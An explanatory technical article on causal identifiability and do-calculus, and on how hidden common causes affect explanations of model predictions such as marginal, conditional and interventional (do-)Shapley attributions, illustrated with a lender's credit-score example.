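Pearl proved that the three rules of do-calculus are valid and conjectured that they are also sufficient. In 2006, two pairs of researchers independently proved the conjecture. Shpitser and Pearl showed that the ID algorithm is complete, meaning it finds a formula whenever one exists, and that each of its steps can be reproduced with do-calculus. Huang and Valtorta proved that an earlier algorithm by Tian and Pearl is complete, and used a version for general graphs to show that the three rules are sufficient. If the ID algorithm fails, no other method can find the effect from the graph and the observational distribution alone.

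Shpitser and Pearl extended the result to conditional effects, written P(y | do(x), z). Their algorithm uses rule 2 to turn as many observations as possible into interventions, then runs ID. Conditioning can make an effect identifiable. Suppose income (x) affects repayment (y) only through savings (z), and income and savings share a hidden cause. The effect of income on repayment is not identifiable. But once the lender knows a person's savings after the intervention, income gives no further information about repayment, so P(y | do(x), z) equals P(y | z).

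Whether do-calculus is complete depends on what data the analyst has. In *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026) confirm that it is complete for the standard problem, where the analyst knows the joint distribution of all the measured variables, but prove that it is not complete for arbitrary collections of distributions. In their example, the analyst has three tables, each covering two of four measured variables. The tables and the graph together determine the distribution of a fourth pair, but no sequence of do-calculus steps derives it. So an analyst who combines partial records from several sources can't conclude that an effect is unidentifiable just because do-calculus doesn't derive it.

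One of the 2006 results contained a mistake. Under Shpitser and Pearl's original hedge criterion, the effect of X on Y is identifiable if and only if there is no hedge for the effect of any part of X on any part of Y. Shpitser published a counterexample in 2023 and credited Ema Perković with bringing it to his attention.

The counterexample is the napkin graph with Z → Y in place of Z → X, so a degree affects repayment directly and doesn't affect income. The effect of setting income alone is then not identifiable, because {W, Y} and {W, X, Y} form a hedge. The effect of setting both income and degree is identifiable, with the same ratio of two sums as before, except that the result can now depend on z. Under the original criterion, the hedge for income alone wrongly rules out identifying this joint effect.

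Repayment is easier to predict when the lender sets both income and degree than when it sets only income. If the lender sets only income, people still get degrees according to their grades. Predicting repayment then requires knowing how grades and repayment would be related after the intervention, and the hidden causes prevent the lender from finding this out. If the lender also sets the degree, grades no longer affect repayment, and the lender needs only the overall repayment rate.

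Under the corrected, simpler criterion, an effect is identifiable exactly when there is no hedge for that effect itself. The ID algorithm was already correct. But anyone computing attributions that intervene on many combinations of features has to check each combination, because the effect of one feature can be unidentifiable while the effect of a larger set that includes it is identifiable.

### How often are effects identifiable?

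How often an effect is identifiable depends on how many edges the graph has. With two variables, the effect of the first on the second is not identifiable only in the bow graph, which has both an arrow from the first to the second and a bidirected edge between them. If each of these edges is present with probability one half, independently of the other, the effect is identifiable 75% of the time. Plečko and colleagues estimated the probability of identifiability for larger graphs, mostly with five to ten variables, by drawing 10,000 random graphs at each setting. They generated the arrows in three ways and the bidirected edges in two. The probability fell as either kind of edge became more common.

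Back-door adjustment covered more than 70% of the identifiable cases in each of the six resulting families of graphs, and more than 85% in most of them. The Tian–Pearl test, applied after discarding variables that don't affect the outcome, covered more than 99%. Graphs like the napkin graph, where the effect is identifiable but the test fails, therefore made up less than 1% of identifiable cases.

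An analyst who knows that an effect is identifiable will thus rarely need the full ID algorithm to find a formula. Determining whether an effect is identifiable is a separate problem. Plečko and colleagues point out that back-door adjustment could cover 90% of identifiable effects in a setting where only 10% of all effects are identifiable, and it would still fail for most effects.

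## Where can hidden common causes enter the explanation of a prediction?

A trained model is a known function of its inputs. Suppose the lender's model computes a score from income and savings, each measured from its average:

score = income + 2 × savings

The lender can run this formula on any pair of numbers, including pairs that no applicant has ever had. Family background affects the score only through income and savings. In the causal graph, the score is a variable with arrows from those two inputs and no bidirected edges. The same is true of far more complicated models, as long as the list of inputs is complete. If a loan officer sometimes adjusts scores after meeting the applicant, the adjusted score has a cause that isn't on the list.

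Hidden common causes can therefore matter only if they affect several features, or both a feature and the real outcome, which here is repayment. Whether they do harm depends on what the explanation is for.

### Two aims

One aim is to explain how the function turns inputs into an output. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish a person's true features from the numbers entered into the algorithm. The two normally match, but the lender can change a number without changing the applicant. If the lender enters one more unit of income, the score rises by 1 and the savings field stays the same, however income and savings are related in the world. Janzing and colleagues point out that this requires no causal knowledge beyond the fact that the inputs cause the output.

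The other aim is to explain how a change in the world would affect the model's output. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) deliberately don't separate real-world features from the model's inputs. They want to know what the model would predict if a person's income really were different, which might also change the person's savings.

In one of the two bow models described earlier, people save every extra pound they earn, so a one-unit pay rise adds one unit of savings and raises the average score by 3. In the other, income doesn't affect savings, and the same pay rise raises the average score by only 1. Both models fit the lender's records, so we can't tell from them which number is right.

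Janzing and colleagues use do() for changing the input fields, while Heskes and colleagues use it for changing the features in the world. This shared notation makes the literature confusing. Heskes and colleagues call their version "causal" because "interventional" usually refers to changing the input fields.

### What has to be identified

Suppose an intervention in the world sets the features in some set S to the values x_S. The remaining features still vary from person to person, with distribution P(x_rest | do(x_S)). The intervention doesn't alter the model, so a person whose remaining features are x_rest gets the output f(x_S, x_rest). Averaging over people gives

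E[f(X) | do(x_S)] = Σ f(x_S, x_rest) · P(x_rest | do(x_S))

where the sum runs over all values of x_rest. The lender already knows f. It only has to identify how the other features would respond to the intervention, and the outcome Y doesn't appear in the formula at all.

When someone changes only the input fields, the other features stay the same, so P(x_rest) replaces P(x_rest | do(x_S)). The lender can compute the expected prediction in this case by overwriting the fields in S in every past record, rerunning the model and averaging the outputs.

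The corresponding formula for the real outcome is

E[Y | do(x_S)] = Σ E[Y | do(x_S), x_rest] · P(x_rest | do(x_S))

Here the first factor is also a fact about the world. A model that gives the exact average outcome for each combination of features still doesn't supply that factor, because the average describes people who happened to have the values x_S. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, call a model "accessible" if one can evaluate it on any input. Their method also covers inaccessible targets, such as a customer's actual decision to renew a subscription. A model's prediction is the special case where Y is a known function of the features.

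### Features that share hidden causes but don't affect one another

Suppose a model uses income and postcode, which share a hidden cause but do not affect each other. However strong that cause is, setting income removes the edge income ↔ postcode and leaves the distribution of postcodes unchanged, so P(x_rest | do(x_S)) = P(x_rest). Changing the income field in the model's input and changing real income then give the same average output, as Jung and colleagues note.

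An analyst can go wrong by conditioning on a feature such as income when the question is about setting it. Heskes and colleagues discuss an example involving obesity, sleep apnoea and a model that predicts hours of sleep. Suppose that a genetic predisposition causes both conditions and that neither affects the other. The model uses only apnoea and predicts β times the apnoea score. Both scores have mean 0, and people with obesity score x have an average apnoea score of αx, so their average prediction is αβx. But setting everyone's obesity score to x doesn't change apnoea, so the average prediction is 0.

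The condition "don't affect one another" must also rule out effects through variables that the model doesn't use. If income affects where people live through an unrecorded variable, the latent projection contains the arrow income → postcode, and the argument no longer applies.

### A feature that affects another and shares a hidden cause with it

Income and savings are such a pair. The average score under do(income) depends on average savings under do(income), which the lender can't identify.

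The problem affects only some interventions on these features. Setting savings doesn't change income, so the lender can compute the average score under do(savings). If an intervention sets both features, the score is f(income, savings), so no causal effect needs to be identified.

The uncertainty also depends on how the model's formula uses savings. If the formula ignored savings, the lender would know exactly how a pay rise changes the score. With a weight of 2 on savings, the two bow models give effects of a one-unit pay rise that differ by 2, and with a weight of 0.1 the effects would differ by only 0.1. An unidentifiable effect between two features may therefore matter little for a particular model, but the lender needs some outside limit on the size of that effect to know this.

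Jung and colleagues prove that the problem does not arise if every feature passes Tian and Pearl's single-variable test, which checks for paths of bidirected edges from a feature to its children. Witter and colleagues prove that checking the single-feature interventions is enough for explanations that average over many sets of features.

### A hidden cause of the features and the outcome

Conscientious people may save more and also be more likely to repay. If the lender doesn't record conscientiousness, savings and repayment share a hidden cause. This doesn't affect any statement about the score, since neither formula for the average score involves repayment, but it does matter when someone takes "higher savings raise the score" to mean "higher savings make people more likely to repay".

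Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, work out when that reading is justified. They start from the partial dependence plot, a popular chart of how overwriting one input in every record changes the model's average output. If the model gives the average outcome for each combination of features, the chart's formula is the same as the back-door adjustment formula. The chart then shows the input's effect on the outcome if the other features satisfy the back-door criterion, which Zhao and Hastie call a fairly strong requirement.

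Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, show what can happen when it fails. They simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business, so they knew the true effect of every variable. They trained a model to predict renewal from eight features: discount, advertising spending, monthly usage, time since the last upgrade, bugs reported, sales calls, interactions with the customer, and the state of the economy. They withheld the customer's need for the product and the number of bugs the customer had run into, both of which affect renewal.

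The table shows the true effects for a customer who would otherwise have a 50% chance of renewing, calculated from the simulation's equation for renewal. Each row changes one variable and holds the others fixed.

| Change | True chance of renewal | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Need for the product rises by one point | 78% | Not an input |
| Discount rises from 0 to 50% | 54% | Falls |
| Customer runs into one more bug | 49.6% | Not an input |
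| Customer reports one more bug | 50% | Rises |
| Company spends more on advertising | 50% | Rises |

The model gets the direction of the discount effect wrong because sales staff offer bigger discounts to customers who seem less interested. In the simulation, customers with a need score of −1 get an average discount of about 31%, and those with a score of +1 get about 19%. The extra 12 points of discount would raise a 50% chance of renewal to about 51%, while two points less need would lower that 50% chance to about 7%. Need isn't one of the model's inputs, so a large discount serves as a sign that the customer doesn't want the product. Bug reports serve as a sign that the customer does want it, since people who need the product use it more and report a larger share of the bugs they find.

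This is not a fault in the model if the company only wants to forecast revenue, because customers with large discounts are less likely to renew. But if a team cut discounts to raise renewals, the model would predict more renewals while actual renewals fell.

They wouldn't have discovered the problem by moving from input fields to real features. In the simulation's graph, neither discounts nor bug reports affect any other feature, so changing the input field gives the same average prediction as changing the real feature. Both results describe the model correctly, but anyone who read them as statements about renewal would get the direction of the discount effect wrong.

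Projecting out the hidden variables puts discount and renewal in a bow graph. Dillon and colleagues tried double machine learning, which predicts both the discount and renewal from the other features and then checks whether the prediction errors are related. It still found a large negative effect of discounts. For advertising, whose causes are all in the data, the same method worked and found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). Bug reports need no estimate if the graph is correct, because no chain of arrows leads from reporting a bug to renewal. To estimate the effect of discounts, the company would need an experiment or some other source of random variation.

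In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove that, with no unobserved variables and no features downstream of the outcome, changing an input affects the model's output on average exactly when that feature is a direct cause of the outcome. The proof also assumes that the model matches the data's conditional probabilities exactly and that the data reflect the graph. When some direct causes are hidden, Cheng, Xu and colleagues accept a looser link between the model and the world, and count a measured effect of a hidden cause as a suitable substitute for it. Bug reports, for example, would count as a substitute for need. This substitution is reasonable for checking whether a model relies on sensible information, but asking people to report more bugs wouldn't make them need the company's product.

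A model can also mislead us about what affects the outcome when there are no hidden common causes. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Diabetes adds 40 to the reading, and each gram of carbohydrate adds 0.4. A reading of 149 is typical of a diabetic who ate 60 grams, but also of a healthy person who ate 160. For a given reading, a good model therefore predicts a lower risk of diabetes for someone who ate more. The prediction is sensible, but it would be wrong to conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes. The back-door criterion rules out this conclusion because it doesn't allow adjusting for glucose, which is downstream of breakfast.

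### When each aim is the right one

An auditor of a decision procedure needs to explain the function itself. Janzing and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no features that always agree, each equal to 1 half the time, and a function that outputs the first and does not depend on the second. The average output is 1 among people whose second feature is 1, compared with 0.5 overall, so conditioning attributes influence to a feature that the function never uses. Overwriting the second input leaves the average at 0.5, which is the result an auditor needs when checking, for example, whether a lender's formula uses an applicant's age.

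An accurate account of the function is also useful when the function is wrong about the world. Zhao and Hastie describe an algorithm that learned to predict a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The hospital had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. Doctors who planned to use the model to decide whom to admit would need to know that asthma lowers its predicted risk.

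Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested explanations of a model that predicts loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by importance, then replaced them with average values one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from overwriting inputs than when it came from conditioning. This is good evidence that overwriting finds the inputs that most affect the model's output. It is weaker evidence about what applicants should do, because the test also overwrites inputs one at a time, while a real change in income could alter several of them.

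The main objection to overwriting inputs is that it creates inputs that describe impossible people. In the example with two matching features, a function that outputs the first feature and one that outputs the second give the same result for every real person. They differ only for a person whose features disagree, and the data contain no such person. The difference still matters if applicants can falsify one of the features, or if the features might stop matching in future. If neither is likely, the explanation distinguishes between two functions that are the same in practice.

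Explaining the effects of real changes makes more sense when the user wants to know what led to the situation behind a prediction. Heskes and colleagues trained a model to predict daily bike rentals and compared a day in October with one in December. Both were about 13 °C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Overwriting inputs gives nearly the same explanation for both days, based almost entirely on temperature. But 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. An explanation that includes the effect of season on temperature attributes the prediction to both, so it can distinguish a cool day in a mild season from a warm day in a cold one. Heskes and colleagues argue from psychological research that this is closer to how people assign causes, but they leave testing whether it helps in practice to future user studies.

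Its advantage is greatest when a cause acts mainly through other features. A genetic marker might have a large effect on a predicted disease risk by changing a patient's blood chemistry. If the model uses only the blood tests, overwriting the marker would not change the prediction, and a doctor could miss why the test results were abnormal.

*FADO* (2026) points out that in science, the model is often only a means of studying the process that generated the data. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes. Conditioning recovered more of the 40 than overwriting inputs did, because the model they were explaining tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest, while conditioning spreads the credit across the group. However, the simulated response had no hidden cause in common with the genes, so the experiment didn't test how conditioning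 performs when one exists. A biologist choosing which gene to target needs to know its effect on the real outcome, and a hidden common cause could make a gene look important when changing it would do nothing.

The same loan applicant might need all three kinds of answer. To challenge a rejection, they need to know which inputs lowered the score. To plan for next year's application, they need to know how a better-paid job would change all the inputs together. To decide whether they can afford the loan, they need to know how the job would affect their ability to repay, which the score may get wrong.

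## How do hidden common causes change Shapley attributions?

A Shapley attribution divides a single prediction among the model's features. Lloyd Shapley proposed the formula in 1953, in game theory, to divide a joint payoff among players. When the lender explains an applicant's score, the features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between that score and the average score.

The calculation starts from a coalition value v(S) for every set S of features. This is the expected score when only the features in S are fixed to the applicant's values. With nothing fixed it is the average score, and with everything fixed it is the applicant's actual score. Now fix the features one at a time in some order, and credit each one with the change in v at its turn. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

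φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, |S| is the number in S, and the sum is over every set S of features that excludes i. The weight on S is the fraction of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, both weights are 1/2. With three, the weight is 1/3 on the empty set, 1/6 on each single feature, and 1/3 on the pair.

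The credits add up to the actual score minus the average in every order, so the Shapley values do too. Heskes and colleagues list three further properties. A feature that never changes v gets no credit, two features that always change v by the same amount get equal credit, and adding two coalition values adds their attributions. No other formula has all four properties. But all four hold for any v, so they don't help an analyst choose v, and the choice can change the attributions a great deal when there are hidden common causes.

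### Three coalition values

The value function v(S) fixes the features in S and must assume a distribution for the others. The three versions of v in use differ only in that distribution.

- The conditional value uses P(x_rest | x_S). It is the average score among people who happen to have the applicant's values for S.
- The marginal value uses P(x_rest). It is the average score after someone overwrites the fields in S in every record.
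- The interventional value uses P(x_rest | do(x_S)). It is the average score if an intervention in the world gave everyone the applicant's values for S. Shapley values calculated from it are called do-Shapley values or causal Shapley values.

*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) compares the marginal, conditional and interventional values on a model that predicts salary from age, education and seniority. Suppose only education is fixed. The marginal value draws age and seniority from the whole workforce, so it misses the promotions that a degree brings. The conditional value draws them from people with the same education, so it includes those promotions, but it also counts age differences as if education caused them. The interventional value lets education change seniority but not age.

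Software labels can easily mislead analysts. TreeSHAP, a popular program for explaining models built from decision trees, has an "interventional" option that calculates the marginal value, so its attributions ignore every effect of one feature on another. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases use this option by default. TreeSHAP's other option is meant to estimate the conditional value, but Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) report in *shapr*, a paper on software for calculating conditional attributions, that it is often severely biased. They trace some of the confusion to the 2017 paper by Lundberg and Lee that made Shapley attributions popular in machine learning. That paper defined v as the conditional value but proposed an estimation method that calculates the marginal one.

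### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose the lender simplifies its model until the score is just the applicant's savings. It still records income, and it wants to divide the score between the two. Let X₁ be income, X₂ savings and U family background, each measured from its average:

- X₁ = U + E₁
- X₂ = bX₁ + cU + E₂

U, E₁ and E₂ are independent normal variables with mean 0, and U and E₁ have variance 1. The number b is how much an extra unit of income adds to savings, and c is how much a better-off family adds directly, for example through gifts. Consider two possible worlds:

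- With family gifts, b = 1, c = 1 and E₂ has variance 1.
- Without family gifts, b = 1.5, c = 0 and E₂ has variance 1.5.

In both worlds, income has variance 2, savings have variance 6, and their covariance is 3. Because everything is normal with mean 0, these three numbers determine the whole distribution, so the lender's records would look the same in either world.

An applicant whose income and savings are both 2 gets a score of 2. The average score is 0, so there are 2 points to divide. Once savings are fixed, the score is 2 under every version of v. The versions differ only in v({income}), the expected score when income alone is fixed.

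| Coalition value | v({income}) | Credit to income | Credit to savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional, in both worlds | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Marginal, in both worlds | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Interventional, with family gifts | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Interventional, without family gifts | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Income gets half of v({income}). If the lender fixes income first, the expected score moves from 0 to v({income}). If it fixes savings first, the score is already 2, and fixing income doesn't change it.

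The marginal answer describes the formula, as an auditor would want. The score doesn't depend on the income field, so income gets no credit.

The conditional answer describes what we can infer about the score from income. People with an income of 2 have average savings of 3. In the world with gifts, their income causes 2 of those 3 points. The remaining point arises because their families are, on average, one unit better off than the population's. A third of income's credit, 0.5 out of 1.5, therefore belongs to a variable the lender never recorded. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of the mathematics of such methods, lists misplaced credit from unobserved confounders as an open problem in the field.

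The interventional attribution measures income's effect on the score. In the world with gifts, giving everyone an income of 2 would raise the average score by 2, and income gets credit for half of that. Without gifts, the same intervention would raise it by 3. For this applicant, income's credit is b, which the data don't determine.

The interventional answer can fall outside the range between the marginal and conditional answers. Suppose people from well-off families save less of their own money because they expect an inheritance, so that c = −1, with b = 2 and variance 1 for E₂. The variances and the covariance are again 2, 6 and 3. The interventional answer is now 2 for income and 0 for savings, which gives income more credit than either of the other methods does.

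Jung and colleagues offer an argument for preferring the interventional value whenever it is available. They prove that do-Shapley values are the only attributions with four properties:

- they add up to the quantity being explained;
- a feature that has no effect, whatever else is set, gets zero;
- features with the same effects get the same credit;
- for any set of features, the credits add up to approximately the effect of setting that set, with a weighted sum of squared errors as small as possible.

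Conditional attributions lack the second property, because a hidden common cause can result in credit for a feature that has no effect. However, Jung and colleagues state the properties in terms of do(), so only people who already want to know about effects will find the theorem persuasive. An auditor who wants to know which fields the formula uses has no reason to accept the properties.

### Sorting features into groups

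Few analysts can draw a complete causal graph of their features. Heskes and colleagues therefore ask for less information. The analyst sorts the features into groups and puts the groups in causal order, so that features in earlier groups may affect features in later ones but not the reverse. For each group with more than one feature, the analyst also says why its members are correlated beyond what the earlier groups explain. There are two options:

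- The group is confounded, which means that its members share a hidden cause and don't affect one another.
- The group is not confounded, which means that its members influence one another in both directions and have settled into an equilibrium. This option goes beyond the acyclic graphs used so far.

Call the features outside S the free features. The distribution needed for the interventional value is then a product with one factor per group:

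- for a confounded group, P(free features in the group | all features in earlier groups);
- for any other group, P(free features in the group | all features in earlier groups, fixed features in the same group).

Every factor is an ordinary conditional probability, so the analyst can estimate it from records. To calculate v(S), the analyst draws values for the free features group by group, in order, runs the model on the completed record, and averages the outputs over many repetitions.

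The slides *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, by Heskes's co-author Bucur, use an example with seven features in three groups: {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6, 7}. Hidden causes act within the first and last groups. Suppose S contains features 1, 3 and 6.

1. Draw feature 2 from its distribution in the whole population. The value of feature 1 plays no part, because setting one effect of a hidden cause doesn't change another.
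2. Draw features 4 and 5 together, given features 1, 2 and 3. Feature 3 counts even though it is in the same group, because the members of this group influence one another.
3. Draw feature 7 given features 1 to 5, and ignore feature 6.

The marginal and conditional Shapley values are special cases. Putting all the features in one confounded group gives the marginal value, and putting them all in one group with mutual influence gives the conditional value.

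The published pseudo-code matches the formula except that it draws the free features of a confounded group independently, while the formula uses their joint distribution. Suppose two binary features in a confounded group always agree, each is 1 half the time, and the model outputs 1 only if both are 1. The average output is 0.5, but independent draws would give 0.25. The attributions would then not add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

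### Hidden causes that cross the groups

The formula comes from the rules of do-calculus. Rule 3 removes interventions on later groups, because they can't affect earlier ones. Rule 2 handles interventions on earlier groups, but it requires that no back-door path be open from the earlier group to the later one. A hidden cause shared by features in different groups opens such a path. The method therefore allows hidden causes within a group but assumes there are none between groups.

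Family background is a hidden cause of the second kind if the lender puts income before savings in the causal order. Each possible specification would give the lender the following attributions for the applicant above.

| What the lender specifies | v({income}) | Credit to income | Credit to savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income comes before savings | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Savings come before income | 0 | 0 | 2 |
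| One confounded group | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| One group with mutual influence | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

In the example with family gifts, the correct attributions are 1 and 1, but no specification produces them. Putting income first attributes the whole correlation to an effect of income, and using a confounded group attributes none of it to that effect. The method can't represent two features when one affects the other and both share a hidden cause. Heskes and colleagues illustrate their theory with four two-feature structures, none of which combines an arrow with a hidden cause: an arrow from the first feature to the second, an arrow from the second to the first, a hidden cause alone, and mutual influence.

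They say they made this simplification because some effects are not identifiable even from a complete graph, and because they wanted a procedure that people could use with partial knowledge. Parafita and colleagues describe the partial order as a way to avoid dealing with hidden confounders. That is fair for relations between groups but a bit harsh for those within groups, where the analyst's label can change the attributions. In the earlier example of obesity and sleep apnoea, marking the pair as confounded correctly reduces obesity's credit to zero.

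The cost is that the procedure always returns a number. Nothing in the output warns the lender that a hidden cause crosses its groups.

### The bike rental data

Heskes and colleagues tested the method on two years of daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. They trained a model on 80% of the 731 days, using seven features, and explained its predictions for the rest. They put the features in three groups:

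1. the number of days since the start of 2011, which captures the growth of the service;
2. two variables that together encode the time of year, marked as confounded;
3. temperature, perceived temperature, wind speed and humidity, marked as not confounded.

The third label reflects ignorance more than knowledge, since they say they had no clue how to represent the relations among the weather variables.

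Causal attributions gave the time of year much more of the credit for busy summers and quiet winters than marginal attributions did. This is why they distinguished the two 13 °C days described earlier.

This case suits the method because its crucial assumption, that no hidden cause affects both the date and the weather, holds: nothing affects the date. The estimates are rougher, because Heskes and colleagues fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the features. The number of days since the start of 2011 determines the time of year exactly, in a cycle that a normal distribution can't represent. The correct attributions for these predictions are also unknown, so the illustration shows only that the attributions look sensible, not that they are accurate.

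The assumption is much harder to defend when the features describe people. Income, education and housing share many causes, and a dataset will rarely contain all of them. Bucur lists several applications in health care, including work by Banerjee and colleagues on socioeconomic measures and the spread of COVID-19 in the United States. They considered three plausible partial graphs, a sensible check on whether the results depend on the order. But if each graph rules out hidden causes between its groups, agreement among the three is not evidence that none exist.

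Heskes and colleagues also compared their results with asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and colleagues had proposed earlier. These average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. By Jullum and colleagues' count, this leaves 20 of the 128 possible sets of features with the bike data's three groups. The original version uses the conditional value, so it doesn't remove the influence of hidden causes. For the lender's applicant, with income first, it gives 3 to income and −1 to savings in both worlds. On the bike data, it put nearly all the emphasis on the time of year.

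Asymmetric values can also change abruptly with the assumed order. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features equals 1, and each feature equals 1 half the time. For a prediction of 1, each feature gets 0.25. If the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from the first feature to the second, the asymmetric values jump to 0 and 0.5, although the data and the model are unchanged. The ordinary causal Shapley values stay at 0.25 each.

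### Conditioning on correlated features

Analysts without a causal order might hope to remove the influence of a hidden cause by conditioning on the features it affects. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, tested this with a measure of importance that isn't a Shapley value but tackles the same problem of correlated features. For each feature, their method picks a few others that are strongly related to it, its neighbours. It then compares two amounts of information about the model's output:

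- the unique information, which the feature adds once its neighbours are known;
- the total information, which the feature and its neighbours carry together.

The score is 2 × unique / (unique + total). It ranges from 0, for a feature that adds nothing to its neighbours, to 1, for a feature whose neighbours carry no information of their own.

In their experiment, a hidden variable L affects two features, X₁ = aL + E₁ and X₂ = aL + E₂. The output depends on X₁, an independent feature X₃ and noise, but not on X₂. As a rises from 0 to 1, X₂ becomes more closely related to the output. When X₁ is among its neighbours, X₂ gets much less credit. Its exact score is zero for every a, because X₂ adds no information about the output once X₁ is known.

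Sengupta and colleagues warn against reading this as a correction for hidden confounding. Their method uses only observed variables, can't recover L and doesn't identify causal effects. The experiment works because L reaches the output only through X₁, which is recorded and is one of X₂'s neighbours. Suppose L also affected a fourth feature that the model used but that wasn't a neighbour of X₂. Then X₂ would still carry information about that feature after conditioning on X₁, and would get credit for it.

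Even a perfect choice of neighbours wouldn't help the lender, because the importance score depends only on the joint distribution of features and outputs, which is the same with or without family gifts. Once savings are known, income adds no information about the lender's score, so its importance is zero in both cases, even though a pay rise would raise the lender's score in both.

Adding some interventions to the calculation doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Martin and Haufe propose computing attributions by intervening on the other features but only observing the feature whose importance is being measured. This prevents errors caused by conditioning on a collider. In one of their simulations, their method reversed the conventional attributions, which had made a high body mass index look protective against diabetes because the model also used two blood sugar measurements affected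 by both.

But observing a feature also picks up associations due to its hidden causes. Applied to the lender's score, their formula attributes 1.5 to income in both worlds, which equals the conditional value and is 0.5 too high if families give gifts. Martin and Haufe assume that there are no hidden confounders, which requires the unmeasured inputs to be independent, and they acknowledge that this is usually an oversimplification.

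## When can do-Shapley values be computed from observational data?

A do-Shapley attribution requires a coalition value for every set of features, and d features form 2^d sets. With 20 features, the lender would have to show that the effect of each of 1,048,576 interventions is identifiable and then estimate it from a limited number of records.

The lender can't simply leave out the difficult sets. Jung and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values are the only attributions with the four properties described earlier, and their proof uses the properties one at a time:

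1. Approximating the effect of every set makes each credit a weighted sum of coalition values.
2. Giving zero to features without an effect forces the coalition values into pairs, as differences v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).
3. Giving equal credit for equal effects means that the weight on each difference can depend only on how many features S contains.
4. Making the credits add up to the total leaves only Shapley's weights.

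Shapley's weights are all positive, so the calculation uses the value of every coalition. Jung and colleagues therefore call do-Shapley values identifiable only if every coalition value is identifiable.

### A condition on features and their children

An analyst could run the ID algorithm once for every set of features, but this takes exponential time. Jung and colleagues offer a much quicker check, which requires that no path of bidirected edges connect a feature to any of its children. This amounts to applying Tian and Pearl's single-variable test to every feature, and the time it takes grows with the cube of the number of features.

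If the condition holds and the outcome shares no hidden cause with any feature, as is always true of a model's output, one formula covers every set S:

E[Y | do(x_S)] = Σ E[Y | x] · P(x) · Π_k ( Σ Q[C_k] / Q[C_k] )

The outer sum runs over the values of the features outside S. The product has one term for each confounded component C_k that contains members of S, and each term sums over the values of those members. When S contains a single feature, the formula reduces to Tian and Pearl's.

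Jung and colleagues apply the condition to a graph with three features. X₁ and X₃ share a hidden cause, both affect X₂, and all three affect the outcome. The graph meets the condition because its only bidirected edge is X₁ ↔ X₃, and neither feature is a child of the other.

When S = {X₁}, the component is {X₁, X₃} and its Q-factor is P(x₁, x₃). Summing this factor over x₁ gives P(x₃). The weight on the remaining features is therefore P(x₁, x₂, x₃) · P(x₃) / P(x₁, x₃), which equals P(x₂ | x₁, x₃) · P(x₃). Setting X₁ leaves the distribution of X₃ unchanged, while the distribution of X₂ depends on both X₁ and X₃.

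In their simulation, all three features are 0 or 1, and the outcome is 3X₁ + 0.4X₂ + X₃ plus noise. X₂ equals 1 whenever X₁ and X₃ both do, and 30% of the time otherwise. For a person with all three features equal to 1, their equations give these coalition values:

| Features set to 1 | Weight on the other features | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | P(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 2.52 |
| X₁ | P(x₂ \| x₁, x₃) · P(x₃) | 3.94 |
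| X₂ | P(x₁, x₃) | 2.72 |
| X₃ | P(x₂ \| x₁, x₃) · P(x₁) | 2.96 |
| X₁ and X₂ | P(x₃) | 4.04 |
| X₁ and X₃ | P(x₂ \| x₁, x₃) | 4.40 |
| X₂ and X₃ | P(x₁) | 3.08 |
| All three | None needed | 4.40 |

Setting X₃ to 1 instead of 0 raises the average outcome from 1.80 to 2.96. But people observed with X₃ = 1 have an average outcome of 2.51, against 2.52 for people with X₃ = 0. The hidden cause makes X₁ much rarer among people with X₃ = 1 (42.5%, against 80%), which almost exactly cancels the benefit of X₃.

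### One check per feature

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it guarantees that the analyst can compute how all the other variables would respond to each intervention, while an attribution only needs the response of the outcome.

Witter and colleagues show that every coalition value is identifiable if and only if the d single-feature interventions are. An analyst with 20 features can therefore check identifiability by running the ID algorithm 20 times, before estimating anything.

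If the effect of every coalition is identifiable, then so is the effect of every single feature, since each feature is itself a coalition. For the converse, suppose that the effect of do(S) is not identifiable for some coalition S. The graph then contains a hedge, which consists of two sets of variables, one inside the other. The larger set includes at least one feature s from S. The smaller set includes no features from S and leads to the outcome along paths that avoid S.

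If we intervene on s alone, the larger set still contains s, the smaller set still doesn't, and routes that avoid all of S also avoid s. The same two sets therefore form a hedge for do(s), so the effect of s alone is not identifiable either.

This short argument relies on the corrected hedge criterion. Witter and colleagues give a longer proof that traces the ID algorithm's recursive calls. They show that s is either in S or a feature whose every route to the outcome passes through S, which is enough to prove the theorem.

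By the theorem, if every feature in a set is identifiable on its own, the set is too. A set can also be identifiable when one of its members isn't, as with income and degree in the earlier counterexample. An analyst therefore needs to check larger sets only if some feature isn't identifiable on its own, to find out which coalition values can still be computed.

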